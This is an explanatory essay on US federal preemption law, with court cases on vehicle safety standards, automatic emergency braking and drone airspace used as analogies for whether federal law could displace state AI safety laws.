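# What vehicle and drone preemption fights suggest about state and federal AI law

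## How federal law displaces state law

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state or local law. In the United States, a state and the federal government can both write safety rules for the same product. Since the 1960s, courts and Congress have had to decide whether a state's rules still apply when the two differ, first for cars and later for drones and automated vehicles (AVs), which a computer system drives. The same dispute now surrounds state AI safety laws, which California, New York and Illinois have passed to address catastrophic risk from the most capable AI models.

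In a hypothetical case, a state legislature requires every new car sold there to have a camera that watches the driver's eyes and sounds an alarm when they close. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), already has a rule on drowsy driving that makes the camera optional. A carmaker could obey both governments by installing the camera in every car, but it wants to keep the choice NHTSA gave it, so it sues, arguing that the state law is void. The outcome depends on the words Congress used in the vehicle safety statute and on NHTSA's reasons for making the camera optional. It can also depend on whether the requirement comes from a legislature or a jury.

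The carmaker's argument starts from the Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to it. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a Congressional Research Service primer for members of Congress, divides the courts' preemption doctrine into two branches. Preemption is express when Congress has written it into a statute, and implied when courts infer it from the statute's structure and purpose. In both cases, the official question is what Congress intended.

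Congress cannot use the Supremacy Clause to give states orders. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), a case about sports betting, the Supreme Court held that Congress may "regulate individuals, not States", so a valid preemption provision has to give private parties a right or put a restriction on them. The provision can still be worded as a ban on state laws, as in the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978. The Court in *Murphy* approved of that act because it gives airlines a federal right to run their business free of state control over fares and routes. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, take *Murphy* to mean that Congress may not bar state laws in a field unless it also creates a federal scheme that regulates the private actors there. The hard question is how little that scheme can regulate, and the answer matters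 for any bare moratorium, meaning a ban on making or enforcing state AI laws for a set period.

### Express, field and conflict preemption

Express preemption cases depend almost entirely on the wording of the federal statute. Congress reuses phrases, and the Supreme Court has applied its reading of a pensions statute to airline and then trucking statutes. A ban on state laws "related to" a subject is among the broadest. The Court relied on those words in 1992 to stop a state from enforcing its own guidelines on airline fare advertisements, although the guidelines set no fares. The railroad safety statute is narrower and lets states regulate until a federal rule "covering" the same subject exists. In a 1993 case about a collision at a crossing, federal speed limits therefore blocked the claim that the train had been going too fast, but the claim about poor warning devices went ahead.

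Other statutes bar state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones. California lost a 2012 case over its slaughterhouse rules because of that wording, even though slaughterhouses could follow both sets of rules. The camera law would also be preempted under that wording, because it adds a requirement. Under the railroad wording, a court would first ask whether NHTSA's rule actually covered drowsy driving or only touched on it.

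Courts can find field preemption without an express preemption clause. They infer it when federal law leaves no room for state rules on a subject, either because the federal scheme is so pervasive or because the federal interest is so dominant. Even a state rule that copies the federal one is preempted if it lies inside the field. Arizona, for example, could not make it a state crime for foreign nationals to go without their federal registration papers, although federal law already punished the same conduct. Perhaps because the doctrine reaches so far, the Court is wary of it. Adkins and colleagues stress that a long and detailed federal rulebook does not prove that Congress meant to occupy a field, and that the Court defines some fields narrowly. Nuclear safety is a federal field, yet California could block new nuclear plants until a state agency found that there was somewhere to put the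 spent fuel, because the Court accepted that the state's reasons were economic. The camera law is unlikely to be field preempted, because the vehicle safety statute allows states to keep standards identical to the federal ones, and Congress probably would not have allowed that if it wanted to exclude states from the field.

Impossibility is the simpler of the two forms of conflict preemption. For example, if federal law forbade the sale of avocados with more than 7% oil and a state forbade the sale of avocados with less than 8%, no grower could lawfully sell avocados in that state, and the state law would be preempted. The Supreme Court has gone beyond literal impossibility, finding a conflict even where a company could have asked the federal government for permission to follow the state rule or could have stopped selling the product.

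The other form is obstacle preemption, in which a company can comply with both laws but the state law frustrates a federal purpose. An Arizona law that let police arrest, without a warrant, people they believed to be deportable was preempted in this way, because it let them do the work of immigration officers in situations where Congress had not authorized it. The camera case depends on this form, because a carmaker can easily comply with both governments. The state's order frustrates a federal purpose if NHTSA left the camera optional so that carmakers would try several devices and the agency could see which worked, but not if NHTSA merely thought the camera was not worth requiring nationwide. The Supreme Court reached opposite results in real disputes of this kind in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) and *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011).

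Obstacle preemption is the most contested part of the doctrine because it lets judges reason from purposes that Congress never enacted. Justice Clarence Thomas called the Supreme Court's approach "inconsistent with the Constitution" in 2009. He later wrote the majority opinion in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* (2026), which concerned a suicide bombing at an American base in Afghanistan. A wounded soldier sued the contractor that had employed the bomber through a subcontractor and had failed to supervise him. The contractor argued that the federal interest in running a war displaced state tort law, the judge-made and statutory rules under which injured people sue for damages. Six justices disagreed, because a federal restriction can displace state law only if it comes from the Constitution or a valid statute.

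Thomas borrowed an example from an older case, and it is similar to the camera. The government orders an air conditioner and specifies its cooling capacity, and state law requires the maker to add a safety feature that the contract does not mention. The maker can satisfy both, so the state duty generally stands. Justice Samuel Alito, for the three dissenters, answered that preemption had never required explicit text. In 1819 the Court stopped Maryland from taxing the Bank of the United States, although no statute expressly forbade the tax and nobody suggested that the Bank could not pay it.

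### Floors, ceilings and savings clauses

A federal floor lets states set stricter rules, while a federal ceiling does not. The hazardous waste statute sets a floor because Congress preserved the states' right to impose more stringent requirements. Wording that bars state requirements "in addition to" the federal ones sets a ceiling. A ceiling can apply even where there is no federal requirement. If NHTSA's choice to leave the camera optional counts as a ceiling, no state may require the camera.

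Congress often limits a ceiling with a savings clause, a provision that keeps named kinds of state law alive. Duke University (2022) warns that a clause's effect depends greatly on its specific wording. There are three common types. Some clauses disclaim any intent to preempt a category of state law, or preserve every state law that is not inconsistent with the federal one. Others provide that obeying the federal rule does not excuse a company from liability under state law. A third type preserves existing remedies, and the Court has read one of these clauses as ruling out field preemption without protecting state laws that conflict with federal aims. In two cases, clauses that save only "State" authority have also saved the ordinances of cities and towns.

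The vehicle safety statute contains both a preemption clause, which allows only identical state standards, and a savings clause, which preserves common-law liability. Congress combines the two when it wants uniformity on one matter and state power on a related one. The Supreme Court's *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC* (2026) concerned another statute with both clauses. Congress enacted it in 1994 to bar states from regulating truckers' prices, routes and services, because state economic rules were stifling competition. The statute preserved each state's power to regulate safety "with respect to motor vehicles."

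Shawn Montgomery lost a leg when a truck hit his stationary vehicle. He sued the broker that had arranged the shipment, claiming that it had hired a trucking company with a poor federal safety rating. The broker argued that if the savings clause covered such suits, the preemption clause would have no effect. The justices unanimously rejected that argument because laws unrelated to safety, such as those on what a trucker may charge, would still be preempted. Justice Brett Kavanaugh thought the case was closer than the Court's opinion suggested, and two federal appeals courts had ruled the other way. It took 32 years to settle whether the words "with respect to motor vehicles" covered a broker, which shows how long the scope of a savings clause can stay uncertain.

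A savings clause may also fail to protect a state law, because a law that falls outside the express preemption clause can still be preempted by implication. In *Geier*, the Court read the vehicle statute's savings clause to narrow its preemption clause, but still found the lawsuit preempted as an obstacle to federal policy.

### Statutes and damages suits

States make safety rules through court decisions as well as through legislatures and agencies. Even if no state requires a driver-monitoring camera, a driver who falls asleep and crashes can sue the carmaker and argue that a car without one is defective. A verdict for the driver binds only one company in one case, but a company that expects more such verdicts will install the camera, so courts often treat the duty behind a damages suit as a form of regulation.

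Whether a preemption clause covers these suits again depends on its nouns. The Court reads "requirements" to include duties under tort law unless the statute indicates otherwise. In 2002 it read "a law or regulation" in the boat safety statute to mean only what legislatures and agencies enact, so it allowed a suit over a boat's safety to proceed. The vehicle statute uses "standards", which could include tort duties, but the Court read it to exclude them because of the savings clause beside it. Even where tort duties count as requirements, a state may usually award damages for breach of a duty that matches the federal one.

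The Supreme Court's *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026) concerned when state and federal duties match. A Missouri jury awarded John Durnell $1.25 million after he blamed his cancer on the weedkiller Roundup, whose label carried no cancer warning. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had repeatedly found that Roundup's active ingredient was not likely to cause cancer and had approved the label without a warning. Federal law bars state labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones, and the Court threw out the failure-to-warn verdict by 7 votes to 2. It reasoned that a manufacturer must use the label the EPA has approved, so the approval is itself a federal requirement and the jury had added to it.

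Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, replied that the federal statute already demands adequate warnings and that Missouri required nothing more. She pointed out that Congress had made registration only preliminary evidence that a label complies, and that the EPA had once fined Monsanto over a Roundup label the agency itself had approved. Her reading would keep juries as a check on an agency that is slow or mistaken. The majority answered that anyone with new evidence can petition the EPA. A petition may correct the label, but it does not compensate someone who is already ill. The ceiling applies only to labels, and the majority noted that a state can still ban the product outright.

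Congress can bar damages suits, but the Court has sometimes hesitated to assume that it meant to. In 1984 the Court upheld punitive damages against a nuclear laboratory whose employee had suffered plutonium contamination, although the regulation of nuclear safety is reserved to the federal government. Congress had provided no federal remedy, and the justices found it hard to believe that it would also have barred such victims from state remedies without saying so explicitly.

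### Who can preempt

Congress can displace state law, and so can a federal agency if Congress has given it the power. Better Balance's *An Introduction to Federal Preemption* (2017) relies on a 1986 Supreme Court decision in which the Court wrote that an agency "literally has no power to act" without a grant from Congress. The EPA's label decisions had force in *Durnell* because Congress had told the agency to make them and had preempted state requirements that went beyond them. Thomas joined the *Durnell* opinion but wrote separately to doubt that agency decisions can displace state law. He argued that the Supremacy Clause refers to "Laws", and that an agency's decision has not passed both houses of Congress and gone to the President for signature. No other justice joined his separate opinion, in which he accepted that companies should likely not have to obey contradictory commands from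 an agency and a state.

An executive order displaces state law only if it rests on a statute or on powers that the Constitution gives the President directly, so President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws could not cancel them by its own force. *Hencely* makes it harder to get around this limit by appealing to a general federal interest. Legal Planet's *An Encouraging Signal About Federal Preemption* (2026) discusses state climate laws, but its reasoning is not specific to climate. It concludes that the administration will generally have to name a specific federal statute that rules out the state law, or show that the state law significantly conflicts with a uniquely federal interest.

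### The presumption against preemption

When a federal statute is unclear, states have long invoked the presumption against preemption, which dates from a 1947 case on grain warehouses. Under it, courts should not read federal law as displacing the states' traditional powers over health and safety unless that was the "clear and manifest purpose of Congress." The Supreme Court has called the presumption a cornerstone but has often decided preemption cases without mentioning it. In 2000 it refused to apply the presumption to state rules for oil tankers because the federal government had long regulated shipping. In 2009 it applied the presumption to drug labels, which the federal government had regulated for a century. The presumption's force is therefore uncertain in fields with a long history of federal regulation, such as aviation.

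The Court retreated more sharply from the presumption against preemption in *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016). Because the statute had an express preemption clause, the Court set the presumption aside and relied on the plain wording. By 2023, according to Adkins and colleagues, several federal appeals courts had held that the presumption no longer applies in express preemption cases, though the Third Circuit still used it in areas that states have historically regulated. *Montgomery* and *Durnell* were both express preemption cases, and neither majority opinion mentions the presumption. A state defending its law against an express clause should probably not count on the presumption, though it may still help where preemption is only implied.

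The justices do not divide on these questions along the usual party lines. *Justice Thomas Assigns Himself A Majority Opinion* (2026), a Volokh Conspiracy blog post from the day of the *Hencely* decision, suggested that Monsanto might struggle to get five votes if *Hencely* was any guide. Monsanto got seven, including Thomas's. The two cases are easier to reconcile than the post implied, because Monsanto could point to a clause that Congress had written and the military contractor in *Hencely* could not.

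### Cars, drones and AVs as comparisons

Fu and Phillips-Robins find that Congress has typically preempted state law on a new technology only when it put a federal rule in its place. Cars fit that pattern. One statute provides for national standards and contains both a preemption clause and a savings clause, and how these fit together has been disputed for sixty years. Congress put a single federal agency in charge of airspace in 1958, before drones arrived, so states started from a weaker position on drones. Congress tried and failed to enact a preemption statute for autonomous vehicles, while states went ahead with their own rules. Of the three cases, this is the closest to the position of state AI safety laws.

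## Vehicle safety standards in the courts since 1966

Until the 1960s, American governments regulated drivers and roads and mostly left car design to manufacturers. A few states had begun to regulate design as well, including Wisconsin, which required front seat belts in new cars from the 1962 model year. By the mid-1960s about 50,000 people a year were dying on the roads, and Ralph Nader's best-selling *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) blamed carmakers for designs that made crashes needlessly deadly. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966.

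Congress wanted fewer accidents, deaths and injuries, but it also wanted uniform standards. The House committee wrote in its report that the public and the industry should have "one set of criteria" instead of many. Those aims conflict whenever a state legislature or a jury wants a safer car than the federal government requires, and the courts have been deciding ever since which aim takes priority.

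### How the federal standards work

The Act directs the Secretary of Transportation to issue safety standards, and the Secretary has delegated this to NHTSA. The Act defines each standard as a minimum. A standard must be practicable, meet a need for safety and use objective criteria. It normally sets a result and leaves the means to the manufacturer. In the early 1970s, for instance, NHTSA required a truck with air brakes to stop from 60 miles per hour within 217 feet on a dry road, without locking its wheels or leaving a 12-foot lane. Truckmakers could use any brake design that met the standard.

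Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the standards, and NHTSA does not approve cars before they go on sale. NHTSA checks compliance by buying some vehicles and testing them. If a vehicle fails, or has a defect that creates an unreasonable risk, the manufacturer must recall it and offer a free remedy. NHTSA can order a recall over a defect in a feature it has never regulated. It can also exempt a limited number of vehicles from a standard, which later mattered to companies building cars without steering wheels.

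Monsanto won *Durnell* by relying on the EPA's approval of its label. Under self-certification, a carmaker cannot make that argument, because it can point only to a general standard and its own statement that the car meets it.

### Section 30103

The Act's preemption and savings clauses are now in section 30103 of title 49 of the U.S. Code. Congress reworded them in 1994 without meaning to change their effect. When a federal standard is in effect, a state may have a standard "applicable to the same aspect of performance" only if the two are identical. State legislatures therefore cannot set a stricter standard than the federal minimum. If NHTSA requires trucks to stop within 217 feet, no state can require them to stop within 200, although a state may adopt the 217-foot rule and enforce it itself. A state may also set stricter requirements for vehicles it buys for its own use, such as police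 cars.

The clause applies to one aspect of performance at a time, so a federal standard for roof strength alone does not stop a state from regulating windshield wipers. But NHTSA has a standard for wipers too, and *Letting A Hundred Systems Blossom* (Tauber and Jones 2019), by two lawyers whose firm represents carmakers, concludes that NHTSA's standards are so comprehensive that states cannot in practice enforce their own performance requirements on cars. New technology is the main exception, since NHTSA often takes years to write a standard for it. The clause covers only vehicle performance, which leaves driver licensing, insurance and traffic rules to the states.

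Under the savings clause, meeting a federal standard "does not exempt a person from liability at common law." A jury can therefore find that a car was defective even though it met every FMVSS. Tauber and Jones think this undermines the whole scheme because a carmaker learns what a jury requires only after the car is on the road, and juries in different states may require contradictory things. Jurors also see the person a design injured but never the people it saved. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that Congress might have accepted some inconsistency because juries enforce safety standards as well as create them, and because they compensate victims, which NHTSA does not do.

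### Freightliner v. Myrick: a suspended standard

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Freightliner Corp. v. Myrick* (1995) began with two accidents in Georgia. In each, an 18-wheel truck braked suddenly and jackknifed into oncoming traffic. One crash left Ben Myrick paralyzed and brain damaged, and the other killed Grace Lindsey. Neither truck had an antilock braking system (ABS), and the plaintiffs blamed the truckmakers for leaving it out.

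Truckmakers had concluded they could not meet the 217-foot rule without ABS, and the ABS units of the time often failed. In 1978 a federal appeals court found that NHTSA had ignored the failure rate and that the rule was neither reasonable nor practicable. The court suspended the rule until the agency had better evidence. NHTSA left the text in the Code of Federal Regulations so that it could easily revive the rule, but had not done so by 1995. The truckmakers argued that the suspended rule still preempted the lawsuits.

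The truckmakers lost 9 to 0. Seven justices joined Justice Clarence Thomas's opinion, and Justice Antonin Scalia agreed only with the result. The preemption clause applies only when a standard is "in effect", and none was. The truckmakers also argued that the absence of a federal rule was a federal decision not to regulate brakes. Thomas replied that NHTSA had never decided that trucks should be free of rules on stopping distance. It had tried to regulate and lost in court, so a verdict against the truckmakers could not frustrate any federal purpose.

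The victims won *Freightliner v. Myrick* (1995) but lost their argument that when Congress writes an express preemption clause, courts may not also look for implied preemption. Justice Thomas wrote for the Court that an express clause supports the inference that Congress did not mean to preempt anything else, but does not require it. Honda won *Geier* five years later on implied preemption, which the victims' argument would have ruled out.

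### Geier v. American Honda: a deliberate mix

In 1992, Alexis Geier hit a tree in Washington, D.C., while driving a 1987 Honda Accord. She was wearing her seat belt, but the car had no airbag, and she was seriously injured. She and her parents sued Honda, arguing that a car without a driver's airbag was defective. Honda replied that FMVSS 208, the federal standard on protecting occupants in a crash, had left the choice to carmakers.

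The justices recounted the long history of that choice in their opinions, which FindLaw reprints. FMVSS 208 originally required only manual belts, and most people did not wear them. The Department of Transportation (DOT) spent more than a decade trying to require "passive restraints", devices such as airbags and automatic belts that work without the occupant doing anything. In the early 1970s it let carmakers install an ignition interlock instead, which kept a car from starting until the people in front had buckled up. Drivers hated it, and Congress outlawed the requirement in 1974. One Secretary of Transportation suspended the passive restraint rule, the next restored it, and a third rescinded it in 1981 after learning that carmakers would comply almost entirely by installing cheap detachable belts. The Supreme Court held the rescission unlawful in 1983.

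Secretary Elizabeth Dole's new version, written in 1984, required passive restraints in 10% of each carmaker's 1987 models, 25% of its 1988 models, 40% of its 1989 models and every car made after September 1, 1989. Carmakers could choose the device, but a car with an airbag counted as one and a half cars toward the quota. The requirement would lapse if two-thirds of the states passed suitable seat belt laws, which did not happen. Dole decided against requiring airbags in every car because they would add about $320 to the price of a car, cost $800 to replace and could injure children sitting out of position. She also feared a public backlash like the one against the interlock. She expected that a mixture of devices would let DOT compare them while engineers improved them and the public got used to them.

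Federal appeals courts had consistently ruled against plaintiffs like Geier, while the highest courts of several states had let such suits proceed. The Supreme Court ruled for Honda by 5 votes to 4. Breyer's opinion, joined by Chief Justice William Rehnquist and Justices Sandra Day O'Connor, Antonin Scalia and Anthony Kennedy, took three steps:

1. The express preemption clause did not cover the suit. If "standard" included jury verdicts, the savings clause would have almost nothing left to save.
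2. The savings clause did not protect a suit that actually conflicted with a federal standard. Breyer read it as removing only one defense, namely that compliance automatically excuses a carmaker.
3. The suit did conflict. A duty to install airbags in every car like Geier's would have defeated both the variety of devices and the gradual phase-in that DOT had chosen.

Breyer gave some weight to the government's brief supporting Honda. He also left room for a suit claiming that something particular about one model made an airbag necessary, because such a suit might affect so few cars that it would not interfere with the mix. Geier lost because she argued that cars in general needed airbags.

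Justice John Paul Stevens wrote the dissent, which Thomas and Justices David Souter and Ruth Bader Ginsburg joined. He doubted that lawsuits could have disturbed the phase-in. Carmakers had faced the same legal risk for years before 1984 without installing many airbags, and any verdict over a 1987 car would come long after the phase-in had ended. Breyer answered that courts judging preemption assume companies will obey the state duty, however likely that is in practice. This rule is reasonable for judges who cannot predict behavior, but it overstates the conflict.

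Breyer's reply on the bonus for airbags is less convincing. Stevens pointed out that DOT had plainly wanted more airbags. Breyer answered that DOT had no need to cap them because the main threat to the mix was that carmakers would install too few. But if the danger was too few airbags, it seems odd to treat a lawsuit pushing for more as an obstacle. The fear of a backlash supports the majority's position better. Airbags had also caused 158 confirmed deaths by April 2000, so the agency's caution had some basis.

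Stevens's most lasting objection was that the states lacked notice. The text of FMVSS 208 did not mention preemption, and the states had no chance to comment on purposes that DOT's lawyers would emphasize years later. He thought an agency that wants to displace state law should have to say so while writing the rule. He added that a federal minimum does not imply that more safety would be unwelcome, citing the British lifeboat regulations that applied to the *Titanic*.

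### Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine: a decision not to regulate

Two years after *Geier*, the Court heard a case about a safety device that a federal agency had studied and decided not to require. Jeanne Sprietsma fell from a motorboat in 1995 and its propeller killed her. Her husband sued the engine's maker, Mercury Marine, for selling it without a propeller guard. The Coast Guard, which sets federal boat standards, had decided in 1990 not to require guards. Mercury argued that this decision was a federal policy against guards.

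In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Court ruled unanimously for the husband. Justice Stevens's opinion first held that the boat statute's express preemption clause did not cover damages suits. It then considered why the Coast Guard had decided not to require propeller guards. The agency had found that the accident data did not justify a requirement and that no single guard design suited every boat. Neither reason implied that states should stay out. The government had also told the Court that the Coast Guard did not consider its decision preemptive.

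The Court left open the possibility that federal inaction could preempt state law if an agency authoritatively decided that no one should regulate a subject. Such a decision could have as much preemptive force as a rule. In *Myrick*, by contrast, NHTSA had made no decision about the absence of a standard. After *Sprietsma*, a company arguing that the lack of a federal rule preempts state law has to show why there is no rule.

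### Preemption by preamble

Agencies publish each rule with a preamble that explains it but is not part of the rule and is not legally binding. Executive orders from the 1990s require agencies to consider a rule's effect on state law, so preambles routinely contain a passage on preemption. Because the *Geier* majority had given weight to DOT's opinion in a court brief, carmakers could hope that courts would give at least as much weight to an opinion published alongside a rule.

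From about 2005, NHTSA used the preambles to its rules to announce that its standards would preempt damages suits. The best-known example came in an August 2005 proposal to raise the force a car's roof must withstand, to protect occupants in a rollover, from 1.5 to 2.5 times the vehicle's weight. NHTSA added that state court verdicts demanding stronger roofs could conflict with the standard, because carmakers might respond with heavier roofs that made cars more likely to roll over. The engineering concern was real, but the passage would also have ended lawsuits that Congress had apparently meant to save, and critics called the practice "preemption by preamble."

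The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did the same for prescription drugs in 2006, and the Supreme Court considered its preamble in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). A clinic treating Diana Levine, a Vermont musician, for a migraine injected the anti-nausea drug Phenergan directly into a vein. The drug entered an artery and caused gangrene, and surgeons amputated her forearm. A jury found the label inadequate because it did not rule out that method of injection. Wyeth, the manufacturer, argued that the FDA had approved the label and had stated in the preamble that its approval preempts such suits.

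Levine won by 6 votes to 3. Stevens, writing for the majority, held that an agency's mere assertion that state law is an obstacle does not bind a court, and that the assertion's weight depends on how thorough, consistent and persuasive it is. The FDA had proposed the rule in 2000 without suggesting that it would displace state law, then said the opposite in the final version, so the states never had a chance to object. Stevens had complained about lack of notice in his *Geier* dissent, and it was now one of the majority's reasons for disregarding an agency's opinion. The FDA had also long regarded lawsuits as a useful supplement to its own work. Stevens distinguished *Geier* because DOT had adopted a specific plan in that case through formal rulemaking and explained at the time why it wanted a mixture of devices.

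NHTSA changed its position the same spring. When it issued the final roof standard, it wrote that it foresaw no conflict with state tort law. On May 20, 2009, President Obama told agencies to stop putting statements of preemptive intent in preambles unless the regulation itself contained a preemption provision, and to review their rules from the previous ten years. In later notices, NHTSA described its standards as minimums that juries may exceed. It did so again in a March 2020 proposal on AVs, under President Trump, so the change outlasted the Obama administration. A president could withdraw the 2009 instructions, but *Wyeth* would still limit how far a preamble could go in preempting state law.

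### Williamson v. Mazda: a choice left open because of cost

Thanh Williamson died in a head-on collision in 2002 while sitting in a rear aisle seat of her family's 1993 Mazda minivan. Her seat had only a lap belt, but the others in the van had lap-and-shoulder belts and survived. The applicable version of FMVSS 208 required lap-and-shoulder belts beside the doors but let carmakers choose either kind for middle and aisle seats. The California courts dismissed the family's suit because of *Geier*, as several other courts had done in similar cases.

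The Supreme Court reversed 8–0 in 2011, with Justice Elena Kagan not taking part. Breyer, who had written *Geier*, compared DOT's reasons for the two choices. When DOT wrote the belt rule in 1989, it was not worried about public acceptance, did not want a mixture of belts, and believed that lap-and-shoulder belts were safer. It left them optional in those seats mainly because they would cost more there for less benefit, and partly because a shoulder belt might block the aisle. Breyer reasoned that nearly every safety standard involves a judgment about cost. If each such judgment preempted stricter state rules, nearly every federal minimum would become a maximum and the savings clause would protect very little.

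Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined the opinion and wrote separately to emphasize that a regulation does not make preserving a choice a federal objective just by offering that choice. Thomas agreed only with the result. He thought the savings clause settled the matter without any inquiry into what DOT had wanted, a view close to his position in 2000.

The federal government supported the injured side in *Myrick*, *Sprietsma* and *Williamson* and the manufacturer in *Geier*, and was on the winning side all four times. It also supported the manufacturer in *Wyeth*, where the agency's position was new, and lost. Five cases are too few to separate the influence of the government's opinion from the strength of the arguments it backed. Still, a carmaker that relies on an agency's purposes is in a weak position if the agency disowns them.

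### One lawsuit under three federal rules

A lawsuit over a missing driver-monitoring camera would show how much these distinctions matter. A driver falls asleep, crosses the center line and is severely injured. She sues the carmaker, arguing that a camera and an alarm would have woken her.

If NHTSA has no standard on drowsy driving, the suit goes ahead because, as in *Myrick*, a verdict would not contradict any federal duty. For the same reason, the state legislature is free to require cameras. The same is true if NHTSA considered requiring cameras and declined because it lacked data. To block the suit, the carmaker would need evidence that NHTSA thought cameras should remain optional everywhere, for example because it had found that false alarms distract drivers. The driver must still prove that the design was defective and that a camera would have prevented the crash.

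Now suppose that NHTSA requires every car to sound an alarm when it drifts out of its lane, and that her car complied. This is a minimum standard, so the savings clause preserves her suit. The carmaker can show the jury that it complied as evidence of reasonable care, but compliance is not a complete defense. The state legislature, however, cannot require a camera if cameras and lane alarms concern the same aspect of performance. The carmaker will describe that aspect broadly, as alerting sleepy drivers, while the state will describe it narrowly, as detecting lane departure.

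Finally, suppose that NHTSA lets each carmaker choose among a camera, a steering sensor and a seat sensor, and phases them in over four years, because it wants to compare the devices and thinks drivers may rebel if every car films them. A suit claiming that the plaintiff's car should have had a camera would now resemble *Geier* and probably fail, because a duty to install cameras in all cars would end the comparison. The plaintiff might do better by arguing that her model's steering made the steering sensor useless, so this car in particular needed a camera. Her suit might also survive if NHTSA offered the same three choices but gave cost as its reason. The wording of the regulation could be identical in both cases, so a court would have to read the agency's explanation to tell them apart.

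### Varela v. FCA and automatic emergency braking

The Arizona Supreme Court's *Varela v. FCA US LLC* (2022) raised these questions about automatic emergency braking (AEB), which uses sensors to detect an imminent crash and applies the brakes if the driver does not. A 2014 Jeep Grand Cherokee had hit Melissa Varela's stopped car at high speed, injuring her and killing her four-year-old daughter, Vivian. AEB was standard on the Jeep's two most expensive versions and optional on two others, including the one that hit her. Varela sued the manufacturer, Fiat Chrysler. One of her lawyers told Insurance Journal (2022) that the system costs carmakers about $100 and that buyers could get it only in a bundle with features such as leather seats.

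No federal standard required automatic emergency braking (AEB) when Varela's claim against Fiat Chrysler arose. NHTSA had refused in January 2017 to start writing one, and Fiat Chrysler argued that this refusal amounted to a federal policy of letting carmakers choose whether to install AEB. In *Dashi v. Nissan North America* (2019), the Arizona Court of Appeals treated a similar claim over a 2008 Nissan as preempted, but another panel of the court let Varela's claim proceed a year later.

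The state supreme court sided with Varela. Fiat Chrysler's best evidence was a passage in NHTSA's 2017 notice, which warned that an early mandate might stifle innovation and delay better versions of the technology. The court noted that this passage was background and not one of the agency's reasons for its decision. NHTSA had refused to require AEB because 20 carmakers had already promised to install it and the agency's safety ratings rewarded them for doing so, because writing a rule could delay the technology by three years or more, and because it had other priorities. These reasons resemble the Coast Guard's in *Sprietsma* far more than DOT's in *Geier*. The court concluded that NHTSA wanted AEB in cars "as quickly and as broadly as possible" and that a verdict for Varela might help.

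The court also shared Thomas's suspicion of obstacle preemption. The ruling binds only Arizona's courts and decided only that Varela could sue. Fiat Chrysler said it would present its other defenses, and pointed out that the Jeep met every federal standard and that AEB cannot prevent every crash.

Tauber and Jones had suggested in 2019 how NHTSA could produce the opposite result for automated vehicles. The agency had floated a research program in which carmakers would test different automated systems on public roads. Tauber and Jones argued that if NHTSA said it needed this variety to write good standards, as DOT had in 1984, courts should preempt suits that would force every company to adopt one design. The argument fits *Geier* well. But in its 2020 proposal, NHTSA said it did not intend to preempt stricter tort law.

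### The federal braking standard

In November 2021, before the Arizona ruling, Congress superseded NHTSA's refusal by ordering DOT to set minimum performance standards for crash avoidance technology. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) describes the resulting rule, which NHTSA issued in May 2024 and which requires AEB on new cars and light trucks by September 2029. A vehicle must avoid hitting the one in front at up to 62 miles per hour, and must brake automatically at up to 90 when a collision with a vehicle is imminent and at up to 45 when it detects a pedestrian. It must also detect pedestrians in the dark. NHTSA expected the rule to prevent at least 360 deaths and over 24,000 injuries each year.

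Carmakers asked NHTSA to reconsider, and their trade association sued in January 2025 after the agency left the rule largely unchanged. The federal appeals court in Washington put the case on hold the next month while the new administration reviewed the standard. On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed to give most carmakers until September 2031. According to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, almost all new light vehicles already have AEB, but tests of 2025 models found that the systems struggle at high speed and in low light. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) called the delay unnecessary and hard to reconcile with DOT's efforts to speed up AV deployment, since AVs also rely on automatic braking. The proposal is open for comment, so the 2029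 deadline still applies.

Carmakers have since kept the promise that NHTSA relied on in 2017. *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), from IIHS, a research institute funded by insurers, reported in December that all 20 carmakers had put AEB on nearly all the vehicles they had promised to equip. NHTSA was right that carmakers would install AEB without a mandate. However, the systems still fall short of what FMVSS 127 requires, and people like Varela were hit by cars built before the promise took effect.

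Future lawsuits will therefore more often concern AEB that worked badly than AEB that was missing. A carmaker might argue that NHTSA extended the deadline so that companies could refine their systems and drivers could learn to trust them, and that a jury should not cut that period short. NHTSA's request for data on false braking would support this argument, since DOT gave similar reasons in 1984. But in *Geier*, DOT had wanted different devices in different cars. FMVSS 127 sets the same minimum for every car, and Congress ordered a minimum. The injured driver probably has the better argument, at least if NHTSA keeps describing its standards as floors for tort law.

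State legislatures are in a more uncertain position. A state seeking to require better AEB before the federal deadline would argue that a standard is not "in effect" until carmakers must comply with it. Carmakers would reply that FMVSS 127 was adopted in 2024 and that its compliance date is part of the standard. If the appeals court strikes the rule down, *Myrick* would apply, and states could set their own braking standards until NHTSA replaced the rule.

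## Drones and the control of low airspace, 2012 to 2026

Congress specified in the vehicle safety statute which state rules may coexist with federal ones, but it never did so for aviation safety. The preemption clause in the Airline Deregulation Act covers only airlines' prices, routes and services. When cheap drones began appearing over houses in the 2010s, no statute divided control of the air above a back yard among the property owner, the city and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft and airspace.

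### Airspace before drones

Section 40103 of title 49 of the U.S. Code gives the federal government "exclusive sovereignty of airspace of the United States," but the Supreme Court held in 1954 that this did not stop Nebraska from taxing an airline's planes. The section also gives citizens a right to fly through the navigable airspace and orders the FAA to make rules for its efficient use and for protecting people on the ground. For most airplanes, the navigable airspace begins at 500 feet over open country and 1,000 feet over towns, and lower where they take off and land. The FAA has set no minimum altitude for drones and generally requires them to stay below 400 feet.

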